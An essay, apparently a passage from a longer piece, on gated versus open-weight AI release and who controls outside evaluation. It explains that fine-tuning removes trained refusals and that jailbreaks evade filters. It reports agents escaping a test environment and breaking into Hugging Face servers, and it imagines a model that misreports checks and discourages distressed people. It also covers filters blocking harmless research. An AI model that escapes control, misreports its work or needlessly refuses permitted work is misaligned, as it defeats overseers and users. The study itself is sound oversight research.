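# Who gets to evaluate AI models: gated access, open release and the safeguards at stake

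## Gated access, open weights and two kinds of safeguard

A company that has trained a powerful AI model has to decide who may use and test it, and on what terms. It can keep the model on its own computers and admit people gradually, or publish it for anyone to download. AI researchers, companies and governments have argued over this choice since 2019. They disagree partly about misuse, since a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. They also disagree about who gets to find out what a model can do. Outsiders can examine a downloaded model without asking the company, but can examine a hosted one only as far as the company allows.

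### Weights

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of small, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. During training, a program feeds the network a very large amount of data and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The developer ends up with a file of weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on that file. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains a copy of the file gets the model without paying to develop it.

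Most people never handle such a file. They type into an app or a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can read each request, refuse it, or replace the model overnight without telling anyone. A user who holds the weights can run the model on their own machine. Their data stays with them, the version changes only if they change it, and they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples.

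Open weights are not much use to people without the hardware to run them. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needed at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total, even at reduced numerical precision. By contrast, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could run on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues conclude that release and access are separate matters.

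In an open-weight release, anyone can download the model's weights, whether or not the developer releases anything else. People often call these models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences.

### Staged and gated release

Developers can keep a model secret, publish it fully, or choose one of several options in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts these options into six levels and places each model by how its developer first released it.

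| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or at most an announcement | Gopher, a language model from DeepMind |
| Gradual or staged | The model in steps, over a period of time | GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI |
| Hosted | Use through the provider's app or website | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2 |
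| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B, a language model from Meta |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J, a language model from the EleutherAI collective |

The staged level fits this scheme a little awkwardly. The other levels describe what an outsider can access, whereas staging describes a timetable, which can lead from any level to any more open one. A later scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has seven levels of access and no staged level.

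Gating concerns which people the provider lets in. Solaiman treats it as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. A company can gate a model without staging its release, by vetting users for years and never widening access. It can also stage a release without gating it, by publishing a small model to everyone and a larger one months later. Some releases combine the two. When the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in 2026, it admitted vetted security partners first, then a broader set of users, and published the weights last.

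Restricting who can download a model does not work very well, because approved recipients can pass the file on and the developer has no reliable way of knowing. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before the planned release of its weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. In the stricter sense, gated access therefore means that only people the provider admits can use the model, and only through a service the provider controls. Staged access is gated access that the provider widens step by step, sometimes as far as open weights.

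### Who can switch a safeguard off

The public usually uses a model as part of a system, which also includes an interface, filters, logs and whatever else the company has added. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, argue that safety measures are better seen as an attribute of the system than of the model, because a model alone lacks the context needed to determine whether a use is safe. This argument raises a problem for open release, because a developer who publishes weights releases the model without the rest of the system.

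Provider-side safeguards are protections the provider runs around the model. Built-in safeguards are in the weights, so every copy includes them. While only the provider has the weights, only the provider can switch off either kind, although users may find ways around them. The following table shows how publishing the weights changes this.

| Safeguard | Kind | What happens to it once the weights are public |
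|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and replies | Provider-side | Anyone running a copy can leave them out |
| Monitoring for misuse | Provider-side | The provider cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
| Identity checks and limits on use | Provider-side | They do not reach people who run their own copy |
| Account bans | Provider-side | A holder of the weights needs no account |
| Withdrawal or repair of a faulty model | Provider-side | Existing copies keep working, and holders may ignore updates |
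| Trained refusals | Built-in | A holder can remove them by fine-tuning |
| "Unlearning", or training a model to lose a dangerous ability | Built-in | A holder can try to train the ability back |
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | Built-in | There is nothing to switch off; a holder has to supply the missing knowledge |

Withdrawal is perhaps the clearest example of a safeguard that depends on gated access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting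 sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but nobody can retrieve the copies already made.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides safeguards more finely into system-level, access, maintenance and model-level safeguards. It judges that the first three become largely infeasible once a model is published. Model-level safeguards remain, but users can fine-tune them away or plan attacks with full knowledge of the model's internals. Some of these safeguards take much more effort to undo than others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of Z.AI and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the filtering of training data as among the most durable, on the grounds that nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. But a user can still supply the missing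 information along with a question.

Users of hosted models get past provider-side safeguards with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to evade filters and trained refusals. Some providers also offer fine-tuning as a service, and customers have used it to override a hosted model's refusals. The provider's main advantage is that it can notice these attempts and respond.

### What evaluators test, and with what access

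An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Many evaluations measure capability, meaning what the model can do. In one competition, for example, an AI agent (a model set up to carry out tasks with little supervision) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Other evaluations measure propensity, meaning what the model tends to do. The fault in GPT-4o was a propensity the model showed in ordinary conversations, so a test of its coding or biology skills would have missed it.

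Evaluators also test how well safeguards hold. For a hosted model, they mostly try to get past the safeguards, and one public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. For an open-weight model, they have to retrain the model as an attacker would and count how many training steps the safeguard withstands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods of tamper-resistant unlearning withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

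How a developer plans to release a model therefore affects what evaluators should measure. Tse and colleagues argue that a hosted model can be assessed as the provider intends to run it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, evaluators need to estimate how capable a well-resourced group could make it by fine-tuning. A test score that is reassuring for a gated model may be worrying for an open one.

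How much an evaluator can learn also depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes access in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, the evaluator can only write prompts and read replies. With white-box access, the evaluator has the weights, can inspect the network's internal values as it computes a reply, and can fine-tune the model. Grey-box access falls between these, such as when the evaluator can see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

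Some tests are impossible with only black-box access. The evaluator cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, so they cannot tell which one caused a refusal. They also cannot use fine-tuning to look for dormant abilities, or use the network's internal numbers to construct stronger attacks. Because the possible prompts are practically endless, failing to find dangerous behaviour shows only that the prompts tried did not produce it.

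*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. This seems compatible with what Casper and colleagues claim, since prompts and replies are enough to show that a fault exists but are a poor basis for concluding that there are none.

Open weights give white-box access to anyone with the hardware and the skill, whereas the provider of a gated model decides who gets it. Casper and colleagues describe a middle course, de facto white-box access, in which evaluators can run any analysis they like on the model through the developer's systems but cannot copy the weights. Open weights do not include what they call outside-the-box information, such as the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. A developer can withhold these from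 the public under either kind of release.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

The dispute took shape in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company had built it in four sizes, measured by number of parameters, or weights. It published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

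*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of the episode. It says OpenAI delayed publishing the larger models so that risks could be studied on the smaller ones first and the public could get used to machine-written text. During the staged release, OpenAI gave gated early access to four research institutions it had chosen, so that they could study misuse, bias and the detection of GPT-2's output. Each first had to reach an agreement with the company.

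OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse, but that result is hard to interpret. Its staff watched public forums, where the people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. The result is also what one would expect if GPT-2 was not very dangerous. Withholding weights also delays access for less time when others can build the same model. Students at two universities had meanwhile reproduced GPT-2 independently, and one group published its version, partly to show that it could be done.

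*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who receives early access to models. One reason was that auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) then offered a general theory of gating. Shevlane starts from the idea that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. If a developer shares only the information, users either know too little to run the model or know enough to do anything they like with it. Microsoft researchers had run into this problem with the chatbot DialoGPT. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so it was unusable except to people who found substitute code online, who could then use it without restriction.

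Structured access means letting people use an AI model while withholding the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. It requires controls on use, such as rules about who may do what, and controls on modification, so that nobody can remove those rules. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API in 2020. He did not count GPT-2, because its developers only released some versions before others and had no control over what people did with them afterwards.

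Shevlane anticipated the objection that this arrangement centralises power in developers. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access and require developers to admit outside researchers, though such outside control was mostly a proposal when he wrote. He also doubted that open release spreads power in the relevant sense, because each person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it but no say over how others do. This second argument has some force when the concern is misuse, but less when it is testing, since a person checking a developer's claims needs only to be able to examine the model.

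People who put safety first disagree about open release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that some of them favour open models because more people can examine them. Critics of gating say it lets a few developers, together with chosen evaluators and governments, decide what gets tested and what the public learns. Others argue that open release removes the filters, monitoring and account bans that a provider runs, and that nobody can undo the release if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

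## What it means to concentrate evaluation power

Evaluation power is the ability to decide who tests a model, what access they get, which questions they examine, what the public gets to read, and what happens afterwards. A company that restricts access to its model starts with all of this power and can give parts to others. These parts are worth considering separately because a company can share one generously and still control the outcome through another.

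| Part | What somebody has to decide | How the choice can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Which people or organisations get in | A developer can pick testers whose methods suit its model |
| Version | An early copy or the final one, with or without filters | Testers may examine a copy that differs from the one customers use |
| Depth of access | Prompts and replies only, or the weights and internal records too | Testers with shallow access cannot search for dormant abilities |
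| Time | Days, weeks or continuing access | Rare faults show up only after many trials |
| Questions | Which risks the tests cover | Nobody looks for a fault outside the agreed scope |
| Publication | Who may edit, redact or delay the report | The public may read only the reassuring parts |
| Consequences | What a bad result obliges the developer to do | The developer may release the model anyway |

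In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that the leading AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

Evaluation power is concentrated when one party, or a small group with common interests, holds most of these parts. Sometimes a single part is enough, so the number of testers is a poor measure of how widely the power is spread. If fifty organisations test a model but the company edits every report, the public still depends on the company's judgement about what to publish.

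*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluation power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what gets tested and how, including what counts as a harm and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that a test needs. In twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, teams with design authority but no infrastructure authority were at most partly independent. That result is nearly true by definition, since the paper counts an evaluator as independent only if it can keep testing without relying on whoever supplies its resources.

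Their second study, which is more informative, covers three joint testing exercises by a network of ten government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. For the 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation, and its staff co-authored the report, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model. They concede that this does not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. The case still shows that an institute can contribute a good deal to an evaluation without having much control over it.

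Evaluators have asked for several parts of this power. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from a group of research organisations about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It asks companies to admit more than one organisation, give evaluators the same access as senior staff, let them keep editorial control, and redact only for listed reasons and for a limited time. But it sets no minimum time for testing, and it does not require a company to delay or change a model after a bad result.

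### Market concentration, unequal benefits and regulatory capture

Evaluation power can be concentrated in a market that isn't, and the reverse is also possible, though critics of gating often complain about both problems together. Ten rival companies could share a market equally while each decided alone who may test its own model, and a monopolist could be subject to a public inspectorate free to test whatever it chose. Competition helps a little because companies can test each other's products, but usually only as customers.

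Unequal access to a model's benefits is different from unequal power to evaluate it. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, describe access in terms of which parts of a model a developer shares, what people may do with them, and which groups may do it. They give the example of a developer that does not allow fine-tuning. This could do most harm to people whose languages the model handles badly, because they cannot improve it themselves. The developer could remove that unfairness by improving the model in those languages, but outsiders would still know no more about its faults. Conversely, an evaluator may get very deep access under a contract that allows only testing.

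Regulatory capture happens when a public regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A company can hold evaluation power without any regulator to capture, but capture can make the problem worse, because officials who rely on companies for expertise may adopt the companies' view of which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues describe something similar among outside evaluators, who often share social networks and ideas about AI risk with the companies' staff. The researchers fear that these ties will weaken scrutiny even if nobody intends it.

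The AI researcher Jeremy Howard combined these concerns in an influential early essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most advanced models. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will be used harmlessly, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. If the law required such a guarantee, he expected companies to keep the full model to themselves and offer everyone else a narrow service. People with the full model could fine-tune it, study its internals and use it to build better ones, so their lead would grow. Others would try to steal it, or seek positions in the companies and government departments that controlled it. Howard also thought that a licensing board would be vulnerable to regulatory capture.

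Most of Howard's argument concerns who can use a powerful model, but one claim bears on evaluation. Howard says that companies with the full model would have an information advantage over everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them. This seems right, since a government that sees only the public service cannot easily check what a company tells it about the model underneath. But the claim supports a weaker conclusion than Howard's, because government inspectors could close much of the gap by examining the model on the company's own computers, without anyone publishing the weights.

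### The argument, premise by premise

The complaint about testing is older than Howard's essay. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* observes, in discussing GPT-2, that releasing a model in stages can make it harder for independent researchers to evaluate it properly. A year later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* added that developers who choose their own early testers risk being accused of favouritism, selective distribution and manipulating how the public sees their product. It proposed a neutral "staged release board" to guard against this and to bring in testers from a range of disciplines and sectors. It also argued separately for releasing models beyond the teams that build them, because those teams are few and, even together, are unlikely to think of every test worth running.

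A staged release board would take over only the choice of testers. Unless its terms gave it more power, the developer would still decide which version the testers saw, how long they had and what they could publish.

The argument that has grown out of these early statements can be set out as follows:

1. Only people whom somebody admits can test a gated model.
2. The developer, or a body close to the developer, does the admitting.
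3. The developer gains from favourable results.
4. Testers who hope for another invitation have a reason to be mild.
5. So some questions go unasked, and some answers go unpublished.

This is an argument about incentives. It could be sound even if every evaluator so far had been honest, and it does not show that any particular report is wrong.

Taken literally, premise 1 is false of most commercial models. Anyone with an account can send prompts to a hosted model, and outside testers found the fault in GPT-4o while the public was already using it. But ordinary users can study a model only after its release, and only from the outside, with the filters on. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models also risk losing access or facing legal threats. The premise is easier to defend if it covers only testing before release and testing that needs more than prompts and replies. This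 narrower claim still matters, because test results can affect whether a model is released if they arrive in time.

Premise 2 describes current practice fairly well. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, writes that developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, which lets the developer decide when assessors come in and how deeply they look. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluation typically happens when a company agrees to it, or commissions and pays for it.

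Legislation could change this. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit group, welcomed draft EU rules that would give the European Commission access to a model's weights and every level of access the provider's employees have. But a law can require testing without specifying who chooses the tester. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring large developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent, but the law names no authority to designate them.

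Whether evaluators are "close to" developers is more contentious. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the ties between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. The map shows that these ties exist, but not whether they have changed any result, and Bak-Coleman says the concern is more about structure and public trust than anyone's intentions.

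Such ties would also be difficult to avoid altogether, because few people outside the companies know how to test these models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that excluding everyone with a past connection to a leading developer would probably be impractical and undesirable.

One objection to premise 3 is that reputation restrains developers, but it does so only in part. A company that hides a fault may lose customers when the fault comes out, and its engineers cannot repair what nobody has found. Both are reasons to want accurate tests, but a company can want accurate results in private and a favourable report in public. Reputation also restrains a company only when people notice a fault and trace it to the model. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery quickly, but if a model helps someone attack a company's computers, the victim may never learn which model it was. Some of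 the people harmed are also not customers. According to economic work cited by Kalkar and colleagues, the parties that engage in risky activities know most about the risks but may still spend too little on understanding them.

The usual reply to premise 4 is that companies also pay the accountants who check their books, but such arrangements have a mixed record. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the ratings stopped reflecting the real risk, and securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings. They contrast this with the review of new medicines in the United States, where drug companies help pay for the review of their trials, but a government agency makes the decision and the companies cannot go to a more lenient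 one.

Financial auditing falls between these cases. A company picks its auditor, but US law bars the auditor from selling it certain other services, and a separate board funded by compulsory fees inspects audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends similar rules for AI, including a waiting period for staff who move between an auditor and a company it audits. The comparison with other fields therefore does little to defend current practice in AI. If anything, it favours a system in which developers pay for evaluations but have no say in who carries them out. Some developers accept this in principle. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the AI company Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

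Evaluators may also hope for jobs with the developers they evaluate. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. METR, a non-profit evaluator, answered "No" for an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, although the checklist question did not require it to. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the hope of future access. This is a harder problem than job offers, because nearly every evaluator has that hope and there is no event to disclose.

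Evaluators also have reasons to be strict. A company that wants the public to believe a result gains little from an evaluator known for going easy on companies. Some evaluators also do not depend on developers' invitations. In a comment on *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety organisation Redwood writes that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but not threaten Redwood's existence. However, Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, sorted hundreds of assessment methods and concluded that each approach trades access for credibility. The evaluators who depend least on a developer may therefore also have the least access to its models.

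A developer can get favourable results even if every evaluator is strict. Suppose that a model has a serious fault and that each of three evaluators, working independently, has a 70% chance of finding it. A developer that uses one evaluator gets a clean report 30% of the time. If it uses all three and publishes only the reports it likes, the chance of at least one clean report is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. No evaluator has been lenient, and the published report is an honest account of what that evaluator found. The argument therefore doesn't need premise 4 if the developer controls which reports are published.

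Unasked questions are hard to document directly because a test that nobody ran usually leaves no record. Disputes over publication are easier to observe. Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Some secrecy is justified. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), points out that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, though it also wants to protect information that is merely commercially sensitive. If a company makes the redactions itself, readers cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company.

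Kalkar and colleagues believe that developers already shape which questions evaluators ask by directing attention to catastrophes. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most of the harm AI systems now do falls well below that threshold. But the focus on catastrophes may have a more innocent explanation, since evaluators and officials have limited time and many of them may sincerely think that catastrophic risks deserve most of it.

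### Three evaluators and one model

A made-up case shows how the parts of evaluation power combine. A company plans to launch a hosted model in six weeks, for office work and programming. The model has three faults unknown to outsiders. With its filters off, it can write working attacks on software that hospitals use. In about one in 200 long tasks, it reports checks it never ran. In long conversations with distressed people, it sometimes discourages them from seeking help.

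Three organisations ask a company to let them test its model. A university clinic wants to study the model's conversations with distressed people, and the company refuses, saying it lacks the staff to support another tester. A security firm gets five days of access with the filters on. A non-profit gets a month of full access, including access without safeguards, on the condition that the company may redact its report.

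The security firm sends several hundred requests for help with attacks, and the filters block them all. It also has time to run 100 long tasks, and it sees no false report of a check in any of them. Because this fault appears in one task in 200, the chance of missing it in 100 tasks is (199/200)¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. With 30 days and 600 tasks, the chance would have been about 5%.

The non-profit finds that the model can write the attacks and works out how often the model misreports its checks. It has no clinicians on staff and does not examine the conversations. The company reasonably redacts the details of the attacks, but it also redacts everything about the misreported checks, which it says is commercially sensitive.

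| Evaluator | What it found | What the public reads | What the public does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| University clinic, refused | Nothing | Nothing | That anyone wanted to test these conversations, or that the model has a fault there |
| Security firm, five days with filters on | No successful attacks and no false reports | The model resisted every attack | What the model can do if somebody gets past the filters, and that 100 tasks were too few to rule out a rare fault |
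| Non-profit, full access with redactions | The ability to write attacks, and the rate of false reports | The model has some ability to attack software, which the filters reduce | That the model sometimes invents its own checks |

The company can now truthfully announce that two independent organisations tested the model before launch. A hospital deciding whether to let the model maintain its software would find both reports reassuring, although the non-profit found the fault most likely to affect the hospital and the company removed it from the report.

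Which faults become public depends on the reporting rules. Kalkar and colleagues want every report to separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess for lack of access, and they would accept "insufficient evidence" as a finding. Under that rule, the security firm would have to state that it could not assess the unfiltered model. The AI Evaluator Forum asks in its letter for a time limit on redactions, which might eventually reveal how often the model misreports its checks.

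Neither rule would help the clinic. It is free to complain that the company turned it away, but it has no findings to report. It can begin its study through ordinary accounts after the launch, but by then distressed people will already be using the model. The refusal may have been fair, since no company can support every tester who applies, but outsiders cannot judge whether it was. A staged release board would at least have the clinic's application on file and could publish its reasons for any refusal.

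## What outside evaluators have been allowed to do

According to the argument about concentrated evaluation power, developers will give outside evaluators little access, and those evaluators will write mild reports. The evidence supports the claim about access better than the claim about mild reports. In 2025, evaluators sometimes had about a week with a new model. By late 2026, a few of them worked inside the companies, and METR had repeatedly criticised Anthropic, one of its hosts. But the companies still chose the evaluators and could still remove material from their reports.

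### Access before release

Developers have given evaluators very different amounts of time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from no access before release to more than 20 working days, though as of January 2026 no leading developer appeared to have given more than 20. An EU code of practice considers 20 days the minimum appropriate for most tests. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had about a week.

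A week is long enough to run existing tests and find obvious faults. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build the software that lets a model work as an agent, or repeat a test that went wrong. Developers have reason to keep the period short, since their staff have to support the evaluators and a long test can delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 working days that the evaluators are testing a version nobody will use.

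Most of this access was black-box, although some evaluators could also read the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. A few developers had let outsiders fine-tune a model or see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, but no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic had shared more with government institutes in Britain and the United States, which received several versions of the companies' filters and details of known weaknesses.

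Evaluators also learned little about what the developer already knew. In one case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. METR would have learned of a serious conflict this way, but it could not use the statement to check how good OpenAI's tests were. Charnock and colleagues worked from published information, so they may have missed cases where evaluators had better access. They concluded that companies could safely offer evaluators more, including fine-tuning and a detailed account of internal tests.

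Longer and deeper tests of a finished model would still miss some dangers. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that nobody could have caught this by testing the final version, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a test of the model alone doesn't reveal. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluator that was seeking to work inside AI companies, but the conclusion seems right, at least for risks that arise before release.

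For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models for the assessment, including their raw chains of thought. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### When safeguards get in the evaluators' way

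Deep access is not much use to an evaluator if the model refuses to do what the test asks. This problem came up in the discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, an essay posted online in mid-2026. The essay warned of a growing gap between the models available to AI companies' employees and those available to outside safety researchers. Its author expected the main causes to be models that companies never released and delays in releasing others. Safeguards seemed a smaller worry to the author, who had not seen any outside safety researchers complain that refusals blocked their work.

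Several people then complained, including one who wrote that safeguards against cyberattacks had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems that might act against their operators. Someone at Forethought, which researches long-term strategy, said that Anthropic's model Claude Fable had often blocked ordinary tasks such as reviewing documents. These were anecdotes from a small group, and some of the blocked requests may have come too close to a dangerous subject. But the blocked document reviews suggest that the filters also stopped a good deal of harmless work.

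The filters on AI research were a particular problem for evaluators. METR measures how much a model can speed up the development of other models, which it cannot do if the model declines to help. A METR staff member wrote that always having to work under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D". OpenAI had let METR test a version of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without safeguards before its release. Apollo did not have access to Fable without the strict filters on AI research.

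The two cases show that an evaluator's ability to test a dangerous skill depended on an exception that each developer could grant or refuse. They do not show that developers favoured METR over Apollo, because they concern different companies and different models, and METR had not said publicly whether it could use Fable without the filters. Security researchers could apply to programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic for looser cyber safeguards, but one participant in the discussion could not recall any such programme for research on AI itself.

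The participants also disagreed about whether evaluators should reveal their special access. One thought METR had good reason to keep quiet, because other organisations might otherwise pester the companies for the same access. Another was confused that people who wanted safer AI were making the companies' arguments for them. The METR staff member expected METR to report a lack of access in its published evaluation, and to complain privately if the model was still unreleased. They expected it to tell the government too if it could not rule out an imminent catastrophe without the missing access.

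The discussion is weak evidence that evaluators soften findings in the hope of being invited back, since nobody in it described softening one. But some people were clearly willing to spare the companies inconvenience when deciding what the public should know, because access depended on the companies' goodwill.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions.

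OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements on different terms from Anthropic's. The agreements were with METR, Apollo, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models).

| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
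| Who set the scope? | Anthropic proposed the role, which includes checking its safety practices and reporting incidents | Each assessor works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI |
| Who may redact or delay? | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |
| Who was left out? | Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish; everyone else has no place in the arrangement | Organisations without an agreement |

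Both companies gave up some control. Evaluators who can talk to employees and watch a model during training may notice problems that nobody thought to test for. Having four assessors also makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on one favourable report, provided their scopes overlap enough for them to check one another's work.

Neither arrangement helps an outsider the company did not choose. The university clinic in the made-up case, which wanted to study conversations with distressed people, would still need the company to admit it. The named evaluators mostly specialise in dangerous abilities, the behaviour of agents and the inner workings of models. They may be better placed to judge whether a model could escape its operators' control than to judge the harm it does to a patient or a schoolchild.

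Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A harsh report could therefore put at risk both the evaluation fee and Accenture's wider business relationship with Anthropic.

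Unlike some evaluators, METR does not take payment from Anthropic for its assessments, but some critics doubt its independence too. The blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

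The argument about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors get their power from the state, so a bank cannot remove them if it dislikes their findings, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the company's promise not to veto reports answers part of the complaint. The promise protects what METR publishes while it has access, but does not guarantee that the access will continue.

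Giving evaluators deep access creates a security problem for developers, because it makes the evaluators a good target for thieves. In a security update of August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Having evaluators work on the developer's equipment reduces the risk but makes them more dependent on the developer.

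### The dismissals at OpenAI

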